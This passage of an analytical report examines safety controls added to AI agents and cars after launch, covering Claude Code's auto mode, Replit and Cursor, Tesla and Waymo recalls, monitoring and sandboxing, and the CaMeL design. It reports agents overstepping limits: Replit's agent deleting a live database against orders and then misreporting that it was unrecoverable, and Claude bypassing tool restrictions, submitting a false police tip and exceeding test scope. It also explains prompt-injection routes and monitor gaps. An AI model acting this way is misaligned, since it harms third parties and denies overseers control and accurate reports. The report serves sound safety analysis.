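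Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database.

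However, users choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live systems so he can verify each step himself. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage, no matter how well people review them. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged trivial problems more often in one mode than in the other. The results from real sessions are consistent with the tester study, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

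### When the user's wishes are unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test of auto mode in early April, less than two weeks after Anthropic described how it worked. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made the user's purpose clear but left open exactly what the agent should touch, how far the effects could spread, or how risky the work was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

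Part of the explanation is that auto mode lets changes to project files through unchecked. Of the 253 actions in the test that changed something, 93 were edits of this kind. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying file instead, which had the same effect. Auto mode did worst when agents were cleaning up old files and other leftovers, missing 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked. Anthropic exempted edits to project files because users can undo them, but that reasoning fails if the file controls something outside the project.

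The exemption doesn't explain all of the filters' errors. Among the 160 actions they examined, the filters missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Their test can't show how common such requests are in ordinary work, but it exposed the same weakness in judging what a user has agreed to that Anthropic had found in its own misses. The check did far better with Anthropic's testers because the commands in that study were clearly dangerous. To find out whether the check should replace an attentive user, researchers would need to compare the two on ambiguous requests, where the user's knowledge matters most. Later outside tests have also found that the check still lets a good deal of harm through. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues,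 2026) found that this happens particularly when an innocent-looking command runs a harmful program.

Anthropic had improved the check by August. The filters now have more information about where code is going, such as whether the destination is public or private, and about whether a command would discard unsaved work. Auto mode should now refuse to send private data outside even if the user asks, which addresses the trick used in the February exercise.

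The safety company Apollo Research tested the check before and after some of these changes by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. That suggests Anthropic did more than patch individual examples, which is what would be expected from the security engineers' view. But Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, so the improvement may not extend to honest misunderstandings.

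In another test, by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the check works, because an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the checks turned off. An automatic reviewer made a larger difference for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. Although Anthropic commissioned this test of a competitor, the drop is good evidence that automatic checks can help a model that is easier to fool.

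### From an option to the default

When Anthropic first described auto mode in March, it warned that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. It recommended auto mode for people who had turned off the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

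The new default didn't reach everyone who might have benefited, because people who had chosen a different starting mode kept it and saw at most one offer to switch. Someone who had set Claude Code to start with all checks off could continue as before. Users who had kept the original mode but written broad standing permissions gained more protection, because auto mode ignores those permissions. Users who had been reading the prompts lost protection if they didn't switch back. Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

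The change also had commercial benefits for Anthropic. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anthropic says corporate users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others, though this may be because enthusiastic users adopted it first.

Longer runs also make supervision harder because someone has to be watching to notice when the agent goes off track. According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They rely on watching for signs of trouble. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and it had worked until 5 a.m.

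Some customers have added their own firm rules. Engineers at Nuro forbid commands that delete whole folders, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These rules don't depend on how a filter interprets the user's wishes, but a rule against one command can miss another with the same effect.

### Replit and Cursor

Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps, had to add firmer limits after an accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no further changes. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

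Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly. He said the company was separating the development database from the live one, making projects easier to restore from backups, and working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. The agent had already ignored a clear instruction, so another instruction would have been a poor fix. Separate databases give better protection because an agent with access only to a test copy can't destroy the original, even if it misunderstands something.

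Replit's changes also resemble what many developers say they want. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were firm limits, a clear view of what the agent is doing, or a way to undo its actions. But a developer must eventually move changes from the test copy to the live database, and that step still needs a check or a careful person.

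The same month, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, withdrew its list of forbidden commands. Users had been able to let the agent run any command not on the list without asking, but researchers at the security company Backslash showed that an agent could run a forbidden command by writing it in a form that didn't match the list. The change left users with a list of commands that the agent may run without asking.

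Cursor's list of forbidden commands had the same weakness as AI Dungeon's blocklist, since there are countless ways to write the same command. A list of permitted commands follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so leaving a command off the list leads to an extra prompt instead of a deleted folder. But extra prompts led many Claude Code users to write permissions so broad that they allowed almost anything, and Cursor users can make the same mistake.

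## Recalls of driver-assistance systems and driverless cars

Years before the makers of coding agents did, carmakers had to choose between relying on an attentive person and setting a firm limit. A car that steers itself is an AI product that acts in the world, and its maker can change how it drives with a software update. Most modern recalls of such systems are software updates that the car downloads without a visit to a garage. In the United States, cars also have a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate whether a recall worked and demand crash and mileage data from the company.

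Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. When Autopilot proved unsafe, Tesla could require more of its drivers. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so Waymo could address safety problems only by changing its software or the roads its cars used.

### What was wrong with drivers' attention

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention by requiring them to keep their hands on the steering wheel. NHTSA closed an earlier inquiry, opened in 2016, without finding a defect. By then, Tesla had added one safety measure after launch, which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if drivers ignored the alerts.

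The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began another inquiry in 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that many of the drivers had kept their hands on the wheel as required but did nothing to avoid the crash. Where video was available, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, from 2018 to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators set aside 377 because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged, or the evidence was unclear. Of the rest, 467 fell into three types. In 211 the front of the car hit something in its path, in 145 the car lost its grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer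 by accident while cruise control stayed on.

The front-end crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA also found that in 82% of the 135 crashes for which it had data on the driver's actions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had been passing Tesla's attention checks. Drivers could pass these checks without paying attention to the road, just as programmers can approve an agent's actions without reading them.

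Crash records can't show how common this is, because they leave out drivers who looked up in time. They also don't show whether people become less attentive as they get used to the reminders. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same drivers from their first weeks with the system. The records do show that keeping hands on the wheel was a poor test of attention, at least among people who crashed.

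A camera that watches the driver's eyes is a better test of attention but has a similar limit. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere. She said monitoring is "still not going to force you to pay attention".

Autopilot's design was part of the problem. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and found that it combined unusually weak attention checks with very few limits on use. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to steer, and shut Autosteer off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer for a moment and then resumed, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved.

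### What Tesla's update changed

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million US cars and accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that Autosteer is off | Optional setting in which steering by accident also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
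| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic lights, stop signs and the like |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in those moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

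Most of these changes are meant to make drivers more attentive. Even when the problem was that people could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, Tesla made its checks stricter and still allowed Autopilot on those roads. The suspension does block a driver from using the system, but only after the driver has repeatedly failed to respond.

Drivers could undo the first change. On cars already on the road, it was off by default, so owners had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on. NHTSA's testers found that they could change the setting even while driving. The drivers most likely to be confused about whether Autosteer was on were also unlikely to look for a setting that would help.

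### The inquiry into the fix

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its 2021 inquiry because of the recall and opened a new one into whether the remedy was adequate. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were front-end crashes, six involved loss of grip, and five followed an accidental override of the steering, so all three earlier types of crash were still happening. In a preliminary test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

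NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives two further reasons for the inquiry. Owners had to opt into the setting and could easily reverse it, and Tesla had released separate updates for problems that seemed related, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall don't prove that the update failed. That is fewer than five a month, whereas NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had installed the update, so the apparent drop may not be real. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, which would allow a fairer comparison. Some crashes would still be missing, because Tesla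 generally gets automatic reports only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that US police record.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years later. The delay is weak evidence of what it will decide, since the agency took about four years to close an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Sudden braking with no hazard ahead is a false positive, and NHTSA judged the demonstrated danger in that case to be low.

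According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), nearly 99% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had received the update by January 2026, but that figure does not measure whether driving became safer.

Tesla has since stopped offering Autopilot to new customers and sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still requires an attentive driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved an inquiry into that system to the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The same article reports that NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into a feature that lets users move their cars remotely. Tesla had updated the software to better detect obstacles and camera blockages, and the incidents had been rare and minor. A software fix can therefore satisfy NHTSA, but this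 one improved the car's perception and did not depend on making a person more alert.

### Waymo's school bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars sometimes failed to wait for school buses. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drive on before those signals ended, when children might still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car already had the updated software.

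Waymo could update its whole fleet so quickly because it owns the cars, and passengers can't decline an update or switch part of it off. But installing the update on every car doesn't prove that the cars now wait when they meet a stopped school bus. The relevant measure is the share of these encounters in which the cars pass illegally, before and after the update. A raw count of illegal passes could rise just because the fleet had grown or the school term had started.

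### Waymo's return to the freeway

Waymo's freeway recalls are a clearer example of a post-launch fix that failed. The company began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix six times, and that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones closing off a lane. Waymo then took its robotaxis off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them.

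NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second is harder to fix because making the car avoid cones more firmly could make it worse at avoiding other hazards. On 16 June, Waymo began sending out software meant to detect construction zones and keep the cars out of them. Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

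On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV noted that the entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps taken after 18 May.

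The order applied only in California, contrary to that headline. Waymo also chose to pause passenger rides on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept operating on ordinary streets, and it continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had reportedly already sent out an update. The other followed 11 cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported on 28 November that the freeway problem had no final fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

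The June update may have kept cars out of many other closures. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many closures its cars passed correctly. Still, the update was supposed to keep cars out of places where people are working on foot, and three cars entered the same closure on one day. The update, made after the first incidents, did not cover all the ways the system could make the same mistake, much as patched chatbots remain vulnerable to reworded requests.

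### A safe fleet with a failed fix

Waymo says, based on its own comparisons, that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. Even if these figures are exactly right, they don't conflict with the DMV's decision.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. A count of injury crashes therefore leaves out cases where a car drives through a work zone without hitting anyone, however dangerous the driving was. An average over all driving can also hide a problem in one part of it. If freeways accounted for 5% of Waymo's injury crashes and freeway injury crashes doubled, the company's overall advantage would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

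The DMV's finding doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways. Some passengers who can't take a robotaxi to the airport will ride with a human driver instead. An overall average can't establish whether Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, but if it does, the ban leaves those passengers at greater risk while it protects road workers. This displacement gives the DMV a reason to let the cars back on freeways once a fix works.

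### Asking for attention or removing a capability

Tesla's remedy added more warnings but let people keep using Autopilot almost everywhere. Its weakness was that it relied on drivers paying attention, when inattention had caused the crashes. Waymo's pause doesn't depend on anyone's attention, because a robotaxi that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. All riders lose freeway service, including the many whose trips would have gone well, but the company gains time to repair the system, as Microsoft did when it temporarily capped the length of Bing Chat conversations.

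Removing a capability is harder when customers own the product. If Tesla had removed Autopilot, its customers would have lost part of what they paid for, while Waymo's passengers only had to accept a slower route. Tesla did have the narrower option of blocking Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

The method also works best when the forbidden area has a clear edge. A map shows where the freeways are, but not which streets will flood. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix for cars driving into floodwater, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and trouble with cars entering flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

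Once a pause ends, people are protected only if the repair works. After the first pause, Waymo's cars returned to freeways with a fix that proved inadequate. This time, in California, the company must first show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

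## How far this history applies to autonomous agents

The argument for applying this history to agents runs roughly as follows. Companies added safety requirements to chatbots, image generators, marketplaces and cars after launch. Controls that had to recognise harmful requests made many mistakes and could be worked around, while those that removed a capability worked for as long as they stayed in place. Companies are releasing agents in much the same way, so controls added to agents after launch should have similar results.

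This history applies to autonomous agents only as far as they resemble the products it covers. Agents differ from chatbots in several ways, some of which make safety controls added after launch work better and others worse.

| | Chatbot | Agent | Late control becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When harm happens | Usually after a person reads or uses the text | As soon as the agent acts | Harder |
| Cost of a mistaken block | One wasted question | Possibly hours of unfinished work | Harder |
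| Who looks for workarounds | Users | Users and the agent itself | Harder |
| What a check examines | Open-ended text | A command, payment or message with a definite target | Easier |
| Who can impose limits | Mainly the company that runs it | Also whoever owns the accounts and services it uses | Easier |

### Actions that finish before anyone looks

Nobody can recall an email an agent has sent, and a payment or a file deletion may also be impossible to reverse, so a control on an agent has to take effect before the agent acts.

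*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation and other hazardous industries to the coding agents that AI companies use internally. Its model of a generic company is based on published safety policies, laws and research, so the findings reflect what companies have disclosed, which may differ from what they do. One concern was a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions. Even a monitor that recognised every dangerous action could raise the alarm too late to prevent harm.

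An action that can't be undone has to be checked before it runs, so a mistaken block interrupts the work. Such interruptions are likely in long jobs even when the check is accurate. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's automatic check, a job in which 500 harmless actions are checked would have about an 87% chance of at least one mistaken block, assuming the mistakes are independent.

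A blocked agent may also keep working instead of reporting that it is blocked. When Davidovich and colleagues put coding agents under strict limits, most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, and few came from agents that gave up early. For one agent, built on xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost of attempting all 89 tasks once rose from about $46 to $123. Users may therefore pay more for work that looks complete but is not.

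### When the agent looks for a way round

An agent may look for a way around a restriction just because the restriction blocks its task, whereas people usually look for one only when they want the forbidden result.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real systems and websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and many of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

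The best-documented case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the site's tip form, saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

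The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The website's spam check had kept the false tip from reaching investigators after Anthropic's controls failed to stop it. An agent that sent a plausible tip to a site with a weaker spam check could have wasted detectives' time for weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its account "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The Philadelphia case fits that description less well, because the task invited Claude to act on whatever page it received. It looks more like a failure to recognise that some forms have consequences. Training an agent to stop when it is blocked would help with persistence but wouldn't teach it which forms to leave alone.

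Restrictions on chatbots and image generators often worked against casual users, who gave up when a simple request failed. This encouraging finding applies less to persistent agents, which keep trying after a block even when they are working for people who would have accepted it. Makers of agents therefore can't assume that only a few users will seriously test their restrictions.

Anthropic said that the October cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

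The UK's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

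That 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the task called for hacking and the testers had switched off the filters that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. But the tests do help show whether a model's training will keep it within bounds when the outer controls are missing or broken, and in these runs the training often failed to do so.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded to the October findings by changing its training and cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access resembles Waymo's decision to leave the freeway, since a model without a live connection can't submit a form to a real police department. But Anthropic can't cut off access for customers who use agents to book travel or search for documents. Testing on copies of websites may also miss behaviour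 that appears only on real ones, which would leave customers to discover it.

### What is easier to check and restrict

An agent's actions leave records that are easier to search than conversations, because a command or a web request has a definite form and target. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of model activity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

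Records help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, from January 2026. The company found it in August while assembling records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had full logs and a strong reason to look, but it still took about seven months to find the incident, and did so partly because an outsider had asked for records.

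A check that acts before each step avoids that delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the filter flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because a persistent agent could try something else if only the action were blocked. But users of a commercial coding agent would be less willing to lose a whole session to a false positive.

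Companies can also narrow an agent's access without retraining the model. They can replace a password that opens an entire account with a key that only lets the agent read a calendar, or one that expires when a task ends. A bank can limit what any automated account may spend, and an employer can withdraw an agent's access to a database, without the cooperation of the company that makes the agent. Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable control over what ChatGPT wrote.

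How quickly a fix reaches users depends on where the agent runs. A company can update a hosted agent for everyone at once, but someone who runs a copy of OpenClaw at home has to install the update and may never do so. Credentials with narrow permissions still restrict an outdated copy, because the bank or employer enforces those limits on its own computers.

These advantages can erode. Carlucci and colleagues point out that published safety policies describe lists of permitted commands in some detail but don't identify who maintains them. Reviewers usually examine one change at a time, so a long series of reasonable exceptions can leave a list that permits far more than anyone would have approved at once. The policies also name someone with authority to temporarily expand an agent's use before an audit, but no one with authority to reduce it. A company may have such a person without saying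 so, but if it has no one, a late restriction could be delayed while managers decide who is allowed to impose it.

### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

Training and filters both depend on a model judging correctly. A sandbox or a credential with narrow permissions limits the damage when that judgement is wrong, even if the agent is trying to get past the limit.

Davidovich and colleagues enforced their limits through the operating system. All network traffic went through a checkpoint that the agent couldn't reconfigure. The agent could read most files but write to only a small area, and it ran as an ordinary user and couldn't become an administrator. Any program the agent started had the same limits. This design is close to the checkpoint that Anderson wanted in 1972. A restriction inside a single tool, like the one Claude avoided with shortened links, is easier to get past because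 the agent may have another way to do the same thing.

Even a well-designed sandbox can fail if it is misconfigured. Anthropic reported that it found no case in its recent evaluations of a model breaking through the sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources, but that models had exploited configuration mistakes. Davidovich and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by testing every restriction before each run and refusing to start if any wasn't working. A company could add that step to an existing product cheaply.

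Limiting what an agent can reach doesn't ensure that its permitted actions are appropriate. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots. A physical safety system can stop an arm from hitting someone but can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. A model that can interpret the situation may be too slow to prevent a collision. The paper therefore argues for several separate safeguards that engineers can update independently and that the robot's main model can't bypass. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how well this arrangement works.

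The same gap exists on the web. Anyone can send a tip to the Philadelphia police, so a sandbox that allowed ordinary browsing would probably have allowed Claude's false tip. A rule that lets an agent read pages but not submit forms would have stopped it, but would also block every useful form submission.

The price of firm limits varies, and some of it comes from surprisingly mild ones. Davidovich and colleagues tested two agents in more detail.

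| Conditions | Tasks completed by GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks completed by Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary user instead of administrator | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| Full limits on network, files and privileges | 53.9% | 74.9% |

Each agent in the table used its maker's own coding software. Losing administrator rights accounted for most of Luna's decline and all of Grok's. The additional limits, which do more to protect other people's systems, made Grok's work more expensive but had little effect on success. Grok's small rise in success may be chance. If this pattern holds for other agents, companies could recover much of the loss by teaching agents to work without administrator rights, as most office workers already do.

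### CaMeL and the separation of reading from acting

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. For instance, an attacker could use a prompt injection in one email to make the agent forward the others. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to prevent this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel booking in their email and send it to their sister.

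1. One model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, extracts the booking, looks up the sister's address in the contacts list and sends the message.
2. Conventional software runs the program one line at a time. It follows fixed rules and doesn't interpret instructions in the emails.
3. When a step requires someone to understand an email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools. It can only return the information that the program asked for, such as the hotel's name and the dates.
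4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. The labels stay attached as the program copies or combines the data.
5. Before any action with outside effects, the software compares the labels with a set of rules. A rule might allow private data to go only to an address that came from the user or the contacts list. If the action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

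An email containing a hidden order to forward the whole mailbox can't add that step to the program, because the first model wrote the program before either model read the email. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack. An attacker can still corrupt the content, for instance by sending a fake booking that the second model mistakes for the real one. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it wouldn't have stopped the Anthropic employee who pasted in malicious setup instructions.

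On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle untrusted text, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Davidovich and colleagues say CaMeL uses 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text for which AI companies usually charge. They also mention Progent, a system that enforces rules about which tools an agent may call. Its developers report that agents mostly remained useful. Progent doesn't change how the model works, so it is easier to add, but the model still reads untrusted text before deciding what to do.

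A loss of seven percentage points is modest given that CaMeL blocks a whole class of attacks. It is also smaller than most of the losses from strict sandboxing, though the tests used different tasks. The larger obstacle to adding CaMeL to an existing product is how much of the product would have to change. Someone must write rules for every tool and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, frequent permission requests will bring back approval fatigue.

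CaMeL also works best when an agent can plan the job before reading anything. A coding agent can't easily do that, because it often has to see an error message before it knows what to try next. OpenClaw's skills are even harder to use with CaMeL, because strangers write their instructions, and CaMeL keeps that kind of text away from the planning model. Developers would have to turn those instructions into declared operations with known inputs and outputs, and few skill authors declare even the access they need.

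The hardened coding tests give some idea of how much existing work depends on the old arrangements. The benchmark's original solutions still worked for only 50 of the 89 tasks, and Davidovich and colleagues had to write new ones for another 32. On one task, the automatic marking program rejected every attempt under the strict limits because it required an incidental detail, although about 81% of the attempts were sound. A business that adds firm limits to its agents should expect similar trouble in scripts and tests that nobody thought of as part of the agent.

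### What the law requires of systems already in use

American recall law applies to cars already on the road. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, exempts many existing AI systems from its most demanding rules, which cover "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 111, these rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly.

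The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The 2026 amendments that banned AI tools that undress people also postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The cut-off for existing systems moved with those dates, so companies have longer to launch systems that will be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

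The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Letting a recruitment tool reject applicants by itself, when it previously only ranked them, would probably qualify, while narrowing its access to a database probably wouldn't. Rebuilding the tool to resemble CaMeL is harder to classify, so the exemption could discourage companies from making the deep repairs that security engineers recommend.

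General-purpose models, which power most agents, have a separate timetable with no permanent exemption. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models had to comply from the start. This timetable matters more for most of the agents described here, because being able to run commands doesn't by itself make a general coding assistant high-risk. But the duties on models mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing serious risks. They don't specify how narrow an agent's credentials must be or when it must ask before acting.

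### How each view reads the evidence

Those who expect safety measures added after launch to stay weak can point out that Claude bypassed limits in individual tools and exploited badly configured sandboxes. Their strongest argument is for choosing some late measures over others, because training an agent not to exploit one kind of gap leaves other gaps open, whereas separating reading from acting removes a route that attackers rely on. Rebuilding also takes more work with every add-on and script that assumes unlimited access, so a company that intends to rebuild should start before its product has thousands of skills.

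Persistence supports the view that safety comes from experience, because developers understood the problem properly only after watching agents work. Anthropic also widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million after finding an incident that the first scan had missed. Learning from use suits agents better than chatbots, because agents' records show what they did as well as what they said. But the police in Philadelphia had not agreed to take part in a trial. Learning from use is easiest to defend when the mistakes affect people who accepted the risk, and developers can't guarantee that when an agent has open access to the web.

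The hardened coding tests support critics of late restrictions. All twelve agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, although nobody in the test was misusing them. Users affected by this may switch the limits off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts, or move to an agent that they run themselves. The critics' strongest recommendation is to restrict only the few actions that could do lasting damage. Payments and deletions are easy to identify as such actions, but submitting a form on a public website is harder to classify because its consequences depend on who receives it.
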